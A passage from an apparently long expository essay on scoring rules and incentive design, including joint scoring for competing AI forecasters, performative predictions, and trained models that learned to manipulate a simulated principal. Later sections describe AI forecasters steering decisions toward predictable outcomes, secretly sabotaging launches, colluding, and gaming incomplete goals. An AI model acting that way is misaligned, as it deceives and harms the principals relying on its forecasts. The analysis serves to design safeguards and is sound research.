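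Slacking can do as much damage as sabotage, and it saves the worker effort. Di and colleagues model two employees, Alice and Bob, who work on a project for two weeks. Each week, each privately chooses high or low effort and then changes the forecast in a market scoring rule. The project's chance of success depends on how many weeks of high effort each worker puts in, weighted by that worker's share of influence. If they have equal influence, each week of high effort by either worker adds 0.25 to the chance of success. It also brings that worker a fixed gain or loss outside the market.

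The market pays by the Brier rule with k equal to 2. Di and colleagues find that the market changes neither effort nor honesty if the outside amount exceeds half the square of the larger share of influence. With equal shares, the threshold is 1/8, or $25 a week at the company's $400 scale.

If high effort earns more than the threshold, both employees work in both weeks and predict success. If it costs more than the threshold, neither works in either week and both predict failure. The proof of this second result also requires Alice to have less than a third of the influence. An employer would not want this outcome, but the employees would not have worked without the market either.

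The threshold is an instance of the cost condition. A market at the $400 scale pays 400 × 0.25² = $25 for correctly lowering the forecast by 0.25. If Bob skips a week's work when everyone expects success, he can earn $25 by predicting the damage, so slacking is unprofitable only if it loses him more than $25 outside the market.

The threshold seems too low, however, for a worker who conceals his slacking. Suppose Bob slacks in both weeks but predicts certain success until his final report. The project then has an even chance of success, and he earns $100 by lowering the forecast from 1 to 0.5. To deter him, high effort would have to earn him at least $50 a week. The model leaves out this plan because it bases Bob's belief about the project on Alice's latest report, even if she relied on a false report from him. Di and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the workers learn is stylized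 and may skew the results.

When effort has no reward or cost, the market changes behaviour. Di and colleagues work out a case in which Alice and Bob have equal influence and the opening forecast is 0.75. Alice slacks in both weeks, Bob works in both, and they don't report truthfully. The project then has a 0.5 chance of success under the model's formula, but the final forecast is about 0.81.

The authors extend the result for rewarded effort to four rounds if the reward is large enough, but they don't calculate how large. Their simulations of longer projects were inconclusive. They note that the model has only two workers, both risk-neutral, and a project that either succeeds or fails. Effort must be costly for both workers or rewarding for both. The proofs cover only the quadratic rule, since the logarithmic rule doesn't work with reports of 0 or 1. The authors call for laboratory and field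 experiments.

The model also assumes that the reward for effort arrives after every round, so the manager must see immediately who is working. A company that can observe its staff this closely has less need for a special payment rule. The result is still useful to an employer who worries that a small internal market will undo the incentives that wages and promotions provide.

If the manager can't observe effort, the forecasting payment has to reward it. The rules of Bacon and colleagues do this, but their guarantee of best effort assumes that extra effort is no burden to the worker. The earlier example added the square of the days left before the deadline to each person's pay. Under that rule, finishing a day sooner earns the worker $8 if the manager has predicted six days, but only $2 if the manager has predicted nine. If he needs at least $5 to make the effort of saving a day worthwhile,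 he will hurry when the prediction is six days but not when it is nine. The company could triple the payments, so that a day saved would earn him $6 even when the prediction is nine days.

Bacon and colleagues also let the worker divide a task into subtasks and choose how many of them to predict separately. As he finishes each one, he learns more about how long the rest will take.

### Traders who can settle the result between them

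Chakraborty and Das study what happens when the traders decide the result themselves and neither choice costs them anything. Their model also has an Alice and a Bob. Each privately receives a signal, which in a company could be whether that person can finish their part of a product. They trade once each, Alice first, and then each chooses whether to deliver. The market predicts the share of parts delivered, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. Bob may not trade, with a probability that both of them know, in which case he acts honestly on his signal.

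If Bob is likely to trade, the two collude without having to talk. Suppose the market uses the $400 scale and opens at 0.5, and Alice thinks Bob can probably finish his part. She raises the forecast to 0.75. She now profits from a higher result, so Bob knows that she will finish her part. If he finishes his too, the result is 1, and he earns $25 by raising the forecast to 1. If he holds back, the result is 0.5, and he earns the same $25 by lowering the forecast to 0.5. Alice stops at 0.75 because Bob would earn more by holding back if she went any higher. In equilibrium he finishes his part, Alice earns $75, and together they take the full $100 that the company can lose.

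Collusion can also make the project fail. If Alice thinks Bob probably can't finish, she lowers the forecast to 0.25 and both of them hold back, even if both could have delivered. The final forecast of 0 is then perfectly accurate, but the company can't learn from it what Bob was able to do.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice can't rely on him to follow her lead, so her forecast equals her honest expectation of the result. As long as her signal gives her some information about Bob's, the company can work out her signal from her forecast, though she may still act against that signal.

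Which of these happens depends on the probability that Bob stays out of the market, which has to be very high for the forecast to be informative. Under the quadratic rule, if Alice is 75 per cent sure that Bob can finish, they collude unless he has less than about a 5 per cent chance of trading. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit rises to 20 per cent when she has no idea whether he can finish. An employer whose product depends on two people should therefore keep at least one of them out of the market.

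This collusion would be harder if holding back cost Bob money. When Alice lowers the forecast to 0.25, Bob earns $25 whatever he does, so he would deliver if he can to avoid even a small cost. She could make holding back more attractive by leaving the forecast closer to 0.5, but she would earn less herself. The most she could add to his reward for holding back is $100, which is again k/4, so a larger cost would defeat the plan.

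### An expert who wants a particular decision

A forecaster with no power over the outcome may still care what the principal does with the forecast. In an example from Boutilier, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and to rent a banquet hall otherwise. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and receives a small kickback if the mayor rents it. She could secure the kickback by exaggerating the chance of rain.

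Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance is at least 0.5, the kickback is $60, and the forecaster receives Brier payments multiplied by $400. If she believes the chance is 0.3, reporting 0.5 lowers her expected Brier payment by $16 but earns her the $60 kickback.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which subtracts the expert's benefit from her payment. Whenever the mayor rents the hall, she pays the forecaster $60 less. The forecaster's total income, including the kickback, is then the ordinary Brier payment, so honesty is again her best choice. Boutilier proves that any rule that makes such an expert honest must be a proper score minus her benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance how she will decide, as long as she promises to subtract the forecaster's benefit, whatever the decision.

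The forecaster might refuse these terms. If she thinks the mayor would rent the hall anyway, she can stay silent and collect her $60. To be sure of a forecast, the mayor has to leave her at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. The cheapest way to do this is to pay her $60 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall. This removes her reason to lie but doesn't reward accuracy. Boutilier advises principals to look for experts whose interests are small or match the principal's. When several experts have interests of this kind, the subsidy appears to grow in proportion to their number, as it does for aligned rules.

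The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. Suppose she knows only that it is between $50 and $66, and she subtracts $50. The forecaster may then still gain up to $16 by lying, so she might exaggerate by up to 0.2. A larger lie would cost the forecaster more than it earned. The mayor's loss is also limited, because the lie matters only if it moves the forecast across 0.5, and near that point the two venues are almost equally good. Boutilier suggests making the payment most sensitive to errors near the probabilities where the decision changes.

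### When the interest is secret

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* considers experts whose interests the principal doesn't know. It proves that no mechanism with a limited budget can guarantee the decision the principal would make if it knew the experts' true beliefs, unless that decision doesn't depend on those beliefs at all.

Small lies cost a forecaster almost nothing under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a city's budget for flood barriers is $10 million times the reported probability of a hurricane. The city pays a forecaster Brier payments multiplied by $10,000, and she secretly earns one cent for every $100 it spends. If she exaggerates the probability by e, her secret income rises by $1,000e and her expected payment falls by $10,000e². For a small enough e, the gain is larger than the loss. Her best choice is to exaggerate by 0.05, which earns her a net $25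 and makes the city overspend by $500,000.

If the city multiplied the forecaster's payments by ten, the overspending would fall to $50,000. It would fall by the same amount if the city divided the original budget among ten experts and averaged their forecasts, provided their combined interest was no larger than the single forecaster's. But each expert would have less reason to prepare a good forecast, as the paper acknowledges. The city could also let its spending depend less on the forecast, though it would then respond less to real danger.

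The paper proves that no payment rule can remove the problem, because the worst-case distortion has a lower bound. This bound is proportional to the experts' combined interest divided by the budget, and it increases as the decision becomes more sensitive to their beliefs. The paper also describes a mechanism that concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive, much as Boutilier suggests. For one family of decision rules, the mechanism's worst-case distortion is within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

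Bribes are easier to prevent than interests that the experts already have. Suppose a construction company promises a forecaster a share of whatever the city spends. The company pays that share on the entire amount but profits only from the extra spending that the bribe produces. If the city always spends something on barriers and its budget for forecasts is large enough, the forecaster exaggerates too little for the company to recover the bribe. A rational briber then offers nothing, and the city gets honest forecasts. The budget has to grow with the briber's potential profit, so the city needs to know roughly how much the company could gain.

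### Whose interests the designer has to know

A company that relies on personal losses to deter sabotage has to know what each engineer would lose by it, including those with a grudge or another job lined up. If it uses a compensation rule, it has to know what each engineer would gain from each decision. An aligned rule instead requires the company to state its own preferences, which it is usually in a better position to know.

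The forecaster's interests still matter under an aligned rule. Suppose a rival promises an engineer $150 if the launch fails, and the company pays her by the Brier rule at the $400 scale with the full $400 bonus. She then profits from sabotage whenever she thinks the launch has less than a 0.375 chance of success. The company can prevent this by adding another $150 to the bonus. It doesn't need the exact figure, because a bonus that is too large wastes money but never rewards sabotage. Under a compensation rule, an error in either direction gives the forecaster a reason to misreport. If the mayor subtracts $80 for a $60 kickback, for example, the forecaster has a reason to understate the chance of rain.

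## Competing AI predictors: scoring without stated preferences

A company that uses an aligned rule has to build its preferences into the payments. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to leave them out. The company asks two or more forecasters what would happen under each action it might take, and chooses the action whose forecast it likes best. It then pays each forecaster its accuracy score minus its rivals' average score. These payments have the same form as the shared scoring rules described earlier, but here they are meant to stop forecasters from steering the company's choice. Hudson has AI systems in mind, particularly "oracle AI", a proposed system that answers questions about the world without pursuing its own goals.

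### Forecasts that change the outcome

A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A report of r changes the true probability of a run to

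r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

If the system reports 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the event's resulting probability equals the report, which is not true of any other report. The table shows the system's expected score under the Brier rule.

| Reported chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.910 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
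| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

The system scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. This report is slightly inaccurate, but the panic it causes makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the system's score more than the error lowers it. Adding a bonus of 1 when the bank avoids a run would make the rule aligned. The highest-scoring report would then be about 0.02, which leaves the true chance of a run at about 0.08. That forecast is also inaccurate, but it calms depositors.

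Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with only one accurate forecast in which an inaccurate one pays better. With two outcomes, a designer who knows how strongly the report can influence the result can make the best-paid report as accurate as they like, but the rule must then penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain level. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best-paid report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10.

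A system could learn to exploit this even if its developers never trained it to influence anyone. Hudson suggests several ways this might happen. The system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever systems score best, including those that score well by manipulation. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts start to affect events.

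### How competition removes the reward for predictability

Hudson's main example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 0.7. One type of patient has a 0.9 chance of dying without extra care and a 0.2 chance with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast above 0.7 leads to a true chance of 0.2 and any other forecast leads to 0.9. The forecaster earns the most by reporting exactly 0.7, which denies the patient extra care.

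The hospital could instead ask for a forecast for each treatment and choose the one with the lower predicted chance of death. Both forecasts can be accurate, as in the Covid-19 example, but a lone forecaster can gain by lying about the rejected option, as the expert did with the suppliers. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected Brier payment of 0.84. If the forecaster instead reports a 0.95 chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and the honest forecast of 0.9 without it earns an expected 0.91. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result means that no other symmetric rule for a single forecaster solves this problem.

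Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, X and Y, who both know the true probabilities. For each treatment, it uses the more favourable forecast, and then chooses the treatment that looks better. It pays each forecaster that forecaster's Brier score minus the other's. In the table, both report the true probability of 0.9 for ordinary care.

| X's forecast with extra care | Y's forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | X's expected payment | Y's expected payment |
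|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | Extra care | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Ordinary care | 0 | 0 |

X can no longer steer the hospital by lying if Y tells the truth, because the hospital believes Y's more favourable forecast. If both lie, the hospital makes the wrong choice, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth.

The general reason is a cancellation. Suppose the chosen action leads to an event with true probability p, and X and Y have reported x and y for it. X's expected Brier score is G(p) − (x − p)², and Y's is G(p) − (y − p)². The difference is

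(y − p)² − (x − p)²

G(p), the part that rewards predictability, has disappeared. An action with an easily predicted result raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster benefits from steering the hospital toward it. X can still affect its payment through its own error, so it does best by being accurate.

Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium with two or more forecasters. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and receives honest forecasts for that action. In the proof for two forecasters, either can guarantee itself a payment of zero by copying the other's forecasts. Since the payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If one forecaster exaggerates how good an action is and the principal takes it, the other can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and so earn more than zero.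 If both understate how good the best action is, either can report it honestly, which makes the principal choose it and earns that forecaster more than zero. Neither situation can therefore be an equilibrium.

This argument works only if the principal believes the more favourable forecast. If the hospital believed the less favourable one, X could block extra care by reporting 0.95, and nobody would test that report.

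The incentive to be honest about rejected actions is weaker. In the earlier supplier example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. Under the Brier rule, X can safely report that B will certainly fail. To punish this error, Y would have to get the company to choose B by reporting more than 0.5 for it, which would be even less accurate than X's report. Under the logarithmic rule, X would risk an infinite loss, because the company might choose B and B might succeed. A principal that sometimes chooses at random can get honest forecasts for every action it might choose. Unlike a principal with a single expert, it can leave actions it considers unacceptable out of the random choice.

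Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition works. To work, such a rule must pay each forecaster a strictly proper score minus the average of its rivals' scores, apart from an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports. The share schedule from the earlier section isn't a counterexample, because it pays more for outcomes the principal prefers.

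### What the forecasters have to know

The cancellation depends on both forecasters knowing the same probabilities. Suppose both know that supplier A has a 0.7 chance of success. Supplier B has only a 0.1 chance, which X knows, but Y believes it is 0.75. If both report what they believe, the company trusts Y's forecast for B and chooses B despite X's accurate warning. X earns 0.42 from Y's mistake.

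Averaging the two forecasts would give X's forecast some weight, but X could then gain by lying. If X is honest, the averages are 0.7 for A and 0.425 for B, so the company chooses A and X earns nothing. If X claims that A has only a 0.1 chance of success, A's average falls to 0.4 and the company chooses B. X again earns 0.42, and the company never tests X's false forecast for A.

The payments also encourage forecasters to seek this kind of advantage, since X can expect to earn more than zero only if Y makes a mistake. Hudson leaves open the theoretical problem of forecasters with different information, but considers it less serious when both forecasts come from the same model. Using copies creates another problem, because a system that expects its copy to match its report will expect to earn zero no matter what it reports, and so has no reason to be honest. To have that reason, each copy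 has to treat the other's report as fixed.

X and Y might also collude. They can't jointly take money from the hospital, because their payments add up to zero, but they may have some other reason to prefer ordinary care. If both report 0.95 for extra care, neither loses anything, and the hospital sees them agree. The mechanism works only if at least one of them would rather earn 0.56 by telling the truth than collude.

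The principal must also be willing to follow its decision rule when the forecasts disagree. A hospital, for example, may be reluctant to ignore the more worrying of two forecasts. Hudson shows that a principal that maximizes expected utility can instead average the predictions of two forecasters. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a preprint of the paper, addresses this by having the principal occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. Averaging also works for larger groups if the forecasters can coordinate to expose a dishonest one.

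Finally, the principal has to describe its actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about individual dishes, so the forecasts could still influence what the diner orders. More detail means more actions to compare, but the principal can repeatedly split them in half and ask which half contains the better choice, which would take ten rounds for a thousand actions.

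### Tests in a small artificial world

Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to choose those that looked better. Hudson deliberately let the forecasting models learn from the effect of their predictions on this choice, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation.

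One experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, a model competed against a copy that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different predictions, which competed. Ordinarily trained models made the most accurate forecasts for the actions the principal chose, because they steered the principal towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Under either form of competition, both measures kept rising, and the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

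A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition between identical predictions reduced the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. Competition between slightly different predictions reduced it faster and by more, though this advantage was statistically significant only over the training that ignored the effect, not over identical predictions. Switching from the logarithmic score to the Brier score, or from the most favourable forecast to the average, made no major difference.

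These results show that the competitive payments can work as a training method, at least on a very small problem. They don't fully test the theorem about a principal who always takes the best-looking action, because the simulated principal chose partly at random. They also test differences in information only mildly, because the slightly different predictions both came from one model. And the models could affect the outcome only through their forecasts.

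### A forecaster that acts in secret

Suppose X and Y both believe that the company's launch has a 0.9 chance of success. If both report this, each receives zero. If X instead secretly makes failure certain and reports 0, X's Brier score is 1 and Y's is 0.19, so X receives 0.81.

Competition makes the sabotage as profitable as it was in an ordinary market. A lone forecaster would gain only 0.09 from sabotage under the plain Brier rule and lose 0.81 under the aligned rule with a bonus of 1 for a launch. Under the two-city method from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, the forecaster would gain nothing by ruining both launches.

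G(p) still cancels, but Y's forecast doesn't account for the damage X has already done to the launch. X can profit from any change that Y doesn't know about, even one that makes the outcome less predictable. If X secretly lowered the chance of success to 0.5 and reported that number, it would earn 0.16. If Y saw the change in time to revise its forecast, X would earn nothing.

The rule for combining forecasts can make matters worse. Suppose the company had another launch plan with a 0.8 chance of success. X truthfully reports that the sabotaged plan will fail, but the company believes Y's more favourable forecast of 0.9 and goes ahead with the sabotaged plan.

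Competition does protect the company against some later tampering. Once X and Y have reported the same probability, their scores are equal whatever happens, so neither gains by changing the outcome. If they disagree, the difference between X's payments for success and failure is twice the difference between their reports. If X reports 0.9 and Y reports 0.8, X is paid 0.2 more for success than for failure, whereas a lone forecaster who reported 0.9 would be paid 0.8 more.

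Hudson replies to the sabotage objection that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. This is a good answer for a system that receives data and returns probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes. It doesn't apply to the company's engineers, or to an AI system that can also run code, send messages or edit the product. Giving a forecasting system access to the company's software might improve its forecasts, but would also let it sabotage the launch.

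A system that can only make forecasts may still be able to influence outcomes through them. Suppose the launch team reads X's report before finishing its work, and a report of 0 discourages the team so much that the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If Y has reported 0.9, X earns 0.36 from Y's error and loses 0.09 from its own, for a net gain of 0.27. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the forecasts from the team or ensure that they affect only the company's choice of action. Written explanations would give X more ways to influence people than a list of probabilities does.

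The way developers train the system matters too. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that separates prediction from deployment. The predictor's training signal does not depend on the consequences of its forecasts, and a separate component decides which ones to release. If this training works as intended, it gives the predictor no incentive to make the world more predictable. Hudson's mechanism is meant for systems that do try to maximize their scores, which are also the systems most likely to use any other power they have.

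### One system to advise and another to predict

Caspar Oesterheld has suggested a simpler way to use two AI systems. One, the adviser, recommends an action, and the other, the forecaster, predicts the action's result. The principal follows the recommendation, pays the adviser in proportion to the utility of the actual outcome, and pays the forecaster by an ordinary proper scoring rule.

At the rates in the earlier two-plan example, the adviser expects to earn $10,000 more by recommending plan A, the better one, than by recommending plan B, the more predictable one. The forecaster can't change the recommendation, so it has no reason to lie about the plan the adviser chose. The company no longer needs to know how much the plans differ in value, as it did when it paid a single expert for both tasks.

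This arrangement also works if the adviser and the forecaster know different things. The adviser recommends the plan it believes is best, and the forecaster reports its own beliefs about that plan. The arrangement doesn't automatically combine their knowledge for the company, but neither the adviser nor the forecaster can profit from the other's mistakes.

The forecaster can still gain from sabotage, but only 0.09 under the Brier rule, compared with 0.81 under Hudson's payments. The adviser would lose money if the launch failed. If the forecaster can affect the launch, the company can pay the forecaster by an aligned rule too.

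The forecaster might also bribe the adviser to recommend something predictable. With the accuracy payments from the earlier example, the forecaster expects $1,200 more if the company uses plan B, so it could offer at most $1,200, far less than the $10,000 the adviser would lose by recommending B. If the company made the accuracy payments ten times as large, the forecaster could offer up to $12,000, and a bribe between $10,000 and $12,000 would benefit both.

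Oesterheld's version requires the company to put a value on the outcome that occurs, while Hudson's requires it only to rank the forecasts. The company can therefore have preferences that can't be expressed as an average. For example, it might reject every plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of bankruptcy and choose the most profitable of the rest. An adviser paid in proportion to profit would have no reason to respect that limit.

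### Taking away the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts

Some training methods can also stop a system from choosing forecasts for their effects, without competition between forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that treat the current probabilities as fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeat the process with the new probabilities. In the bank example, such a method would settle on 0.1 if it started below 0.6 and on 0.9 if it started above. Both forecasts are accurate, and the system doesn't choose between them to raise its score, but the starting point may determine whether the bank survives.

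Heitzig proposes publishing a range instead, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability that would hold without a forecast, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast that this repeated adjustment would reach. If the bank had a 0.4 chance of a run without a forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast were 0.1, the system would report a range from 0.1 to 0.4. The calculation assumes that readers' reaction to a range falls between their reactions to the individual numbers in it.

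A neural network would estimate how readers would react to each possible report, and a separate procedure would use these estimates to find the range. Developers could then train the network for accuracy alone, as long as the training signal didn't depend on which range the procedure selected. Heitzig notes that the network would be hard to check because only the published report can be compared with an outcome.

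The rule also does not depend on which outcome anyone prefers. If the chance of a run on the bank were 0.7 without a forecast, the system would publish a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and the chance would rise to at least 0.718.

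## Does stating the preferences solve the problem or move it?

An aligned rule requires the principal to state its preferences, unlike the rule for publishing a range. A critic could object that this only moves the problem, because the company now has to worry about stating the wrong goal instead of rewarding sabotage. The strength of this objection depends on what a design requires the company to state, and when.

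### What each design requires

| Design | What the principal must supply | When | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned rule for a full forecast | A value for every listed outcome | Before the forecast | Harms that the values leave out |
| Aligned rule for expected utility alone, or shares in the result | A value for the outcome that occurs | After the outcome | Harms that appear after payment |
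| Ranking rule | The order of the outcomes, and the limits on what forecasters can do | Before the forecast | Gambles that make the best and worst outcomes both more likely |
| Plain proper rule with low stakes | What each forecaster would lose by doing harm | Before the forecast | Forecasters who would lose less than the principal thinks |
| Compensation rule | What the forecaster gains from each decision | By the time of payment | Forecasters who can change the outcome |
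| Joint scoring | A choice among forecasts | After the forecasts | Secret actions by a forecaster |

The top two rows use the same payment formula. If the forecaster reports a probability for every outcome, the company must value them all to calculate the expected utility her report implies. If she reports only the expected utility, the company can wait and value only the outcome that occurs.

Boutilier's compensation rule doesn't put the principal's own preferences into the payment, but the principal still needs them to make its decision.

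Joint scoring requires more of the company than the table suggests. Hudson assumes that the principal can compare any two forecasts and that its comparisons never run in a circle. But Hudson also shows that one comparison can be enough if a forecaster first predicts which action the principal will choose. The principal then compares the forecast for that action with a forecast for all the others together.

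Before choosing any of these designs, the principal has to decide whether it wants an accurate forecast or a good result, because that choice can't be derived from a scoring formula. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives the example of Ebola. Different forecasts of an outbreak may provoke different responses, so a health agency may have to choose between the most accurate forecast and the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

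### A launch that is on time and broken

In the product-release market that Shi and colleagues describe, the company has to define a successful release before it can pay anyone. Suppose it scores only whether the product launches on time, because the launch date is easy to check, and pays by the Brier rule at the $400 scale, with the full bonus for an on-time launch.

If an engineer runs the full set of tests, the product will work, but it has a 0.5 chance of being late. If she skips them, it will be on time, but it has a 0.5 chance of being broken. A working product is worth $10 million to the company if it is on time and $6 million if it is late, and a broken one is worth nothing. Skipping the tests lowers the project's expected value from $8 million to $5 million but raises the engineer's expected payment from $500 to $800.

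The plain Brier rule would also reward her for shipping an untested product, but by only $100. The bonus that protects the launch date triples that reward. The next table compares shipping untested with a deliberate delay, which guarantees a late but working launch. The last column shows an aligned rule under which a broken launch is worth 0, a late one 0.6 and a working on-time launch 1.

| What the engineer does in secret | Change in the project's expected value | Her gain under a rule without preferences | Her gain if the company values only the date | Her gain if it also values quality |
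|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the tests | −$3 million | $100 | $300 | −$156 |
| Delays the launch | −$2 million | $100 | −$100 | −$112 |

The column without preferences applies to both the plain Brier rule for the launch date and joint scoring against a rival who still thinks the chance is 0.5.

The problem in the example arises whenever the stated preferences differ from the true ones. An earlier section showed that only a flat fee is aligned with two utilities that represent different preferences. So a rule that is aligned with the stated preferences and pays for any information must reward some shift that harms the company. The engineer may not be able to cause that shift, but the payments alone won't stop her.

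Adding quality to the list fixes this example, but the list can still omit other things the designer cares about. Suppose the engineer raises the chance of an on-time, working launch by moving two colleagues off the maintenance of another product. If that product then fails, she still receives the full reward for the better launch, because the outcomes of the launch question don't include the failure.

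### Gaps in the contract

Hudson says that specifying one's values is a famously difficult part of aligning AI, and cites Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who compare it to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and some of what matters takes too much work to describe or is impossible to prove in court.

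People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. An engineer whose contract mentions only a launch date still knows she isn't allowed to ship a product that doesn't work. She could lose her job for it, and professional pride may stop her anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system would need a similar way to connect its stated goal with the norms around it, and they propose research on how to build one.

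Their comparison weakens the objection for the company's engineers but strengthens it for AI systems. To an engineer, $300 matters little compared with a career. If developers train a system purely to raise its score, the score may be its only incentive, with nothing else to make up for what the formula leaves out.

The comparison also suggests keeping the payments small. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks may do better with weak incentives, because strong ones draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks. In the broken-launch example, skipping the tests earns the engineer three quarters of the payment scale. If skipping them costs the engineer $150 in expected trouble, the company can safely use a scale of up to $200. At $200, the incentive for accuracy is $50 instead of $100.

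Even a goal much simpler than a company's values can be hard to turn into a formula. Sempere and Lawsen examined public forecasting platforms whose stated aim was accurate probabilities. Good Judgment Open, one of the best known, averaged each forecaster's Brier penalty over the life of a question. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and ends in a "no". If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only a twenty-sixth of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74 per cent for those two weeks.

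The company that runs the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the US government forecasting programme, but the other participants had voted against a correction. The platform's designers had misstated a goal that can be stated in two words. Sempere and Lawsen could give an exact repair, weighting each period by its share of the question's planned length. Finding such an error, or proving that a repair works, is much harder when the goal is a company's welfare.

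### Narrow questions need few numbers

A company that asks only whether a product will launch just has to state which outcome it prefers. If it scores the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, it has no other numbers to choose. With three outcomes it has to choose one more number, and with ten it has to choose eight. If the company cares about five yes-or-no features, they can combine in 32 ways, which leaves 30 numbers to choose. If it assumes that how much each feature is worth doesn't depend on the others, it needs only five weights, or four once it has fixed the scale.

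Small mistakes in these numbers do limited damage. Suppose the company states that a late launch is worth 0.65 when its true value is 0.8, and gets the other two outcomes right. Any shift in the outcome probabilities that raises the stated expected utility can lower the true one by at most 0.15. With several mistakes, the limit is the largest error minus the smallest, counting understatements as negative. A company that has listed the right outcomes and valued them roughly correctly is therefore fairly safe.

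Leaving out an outcome is far more dangerous. By scoring only the date, the company in effect gave a broken on-time launch a value of 1 when it was worth 0. The company could have avoided this without precise values by listing three outcomes and ranking them, with broken at the bottom, late in the middle and working on time at the top. Skipping the tests replaces a 0.5 chance of a late launch with a 0.5 chance of a broken one, which ranks lower. Under the earlier ranking rule, with bonuses of 0, 2 and 4, skipping the tests would lower the engineer's expected payment from 3.5 to 2.5, or by $400 at the usual scale.

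The argument from narrow questions holds when a question is narrow because little else is at stake, as with a rain forecast for a party. The launch question looked equally simple only because the company had left quality out of it. How much that omission matters depends on what the engineer can affect. If she could affect only the date, for instance by booking the delivery vans sooner or later, a payment based on the date would be harmless.

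### Valuing only what happened

Oesterheld defends utility-based payments by arguing that the principal never has to write down a utility function, because it can value the result afterwards. For example, a board that never thought about faults beforehand can still recognize a broken product when customers return it.

The engineer then has to predict how the board will judge the result. If she expects the board to value a broken product at 0, skipping the tests costs her $156, as in the last column of the earlier table, even though nobody had mentioned quality when she made her forecast. The board's later judgement lets it fill a gap in the contract, much as a court would.

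This works only if the board notices the harm before it pays. Suppose the board counts a broken product as a success unless it finds the fault. The project's expected assessed value is 0.8 if the engineer runs the tests, and 1 minus half the chance that the board finds the fault in a broken product if the engineer skips them. The engineer therefore loses by skipping the tests only if that chance is above 40 per cent. A software company could reach that level by waiting a few weeks for complaints, but a city that pays for forecasts about a flood barrier may have to wait decades for a flood to test it.

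Hudson raises a different objection to paying by utility. The outcome may change what the principal values, or leave the principal unable to report its valuation honestly. In the company, an engineer could hide the fault or persuade the board that customers were to blame. A more capable forecaster could do this more effectively, and would be paid for a favourable assessment whether or not it was true.

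The board also has a motive to undervalue the launch. At the $400 scale, an engineer who has reported an expected utility of 0.8 receives $64 less if the board values a perfect launch at 0.9 instead of 1. With twenty engineers, the company saves $1,280. If the engineers expect this, they will report lower values and have less reason to improve the launch. An outside assessor with a fixed fee would not have this motive, but would need to understand what the company wants.

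Valuing results afterwards is therefore most useful when harm shows up quickly and the forecaster can't influence the people who judge it. In those cases it answers much of the objection, including the part about unforeseen harms.

### Leaving preferences out of the score

Under joint scoring, the company uses its preferences only when it chooses among the forecasts. It is unclear whether making that choice is easier than stating a utility function.

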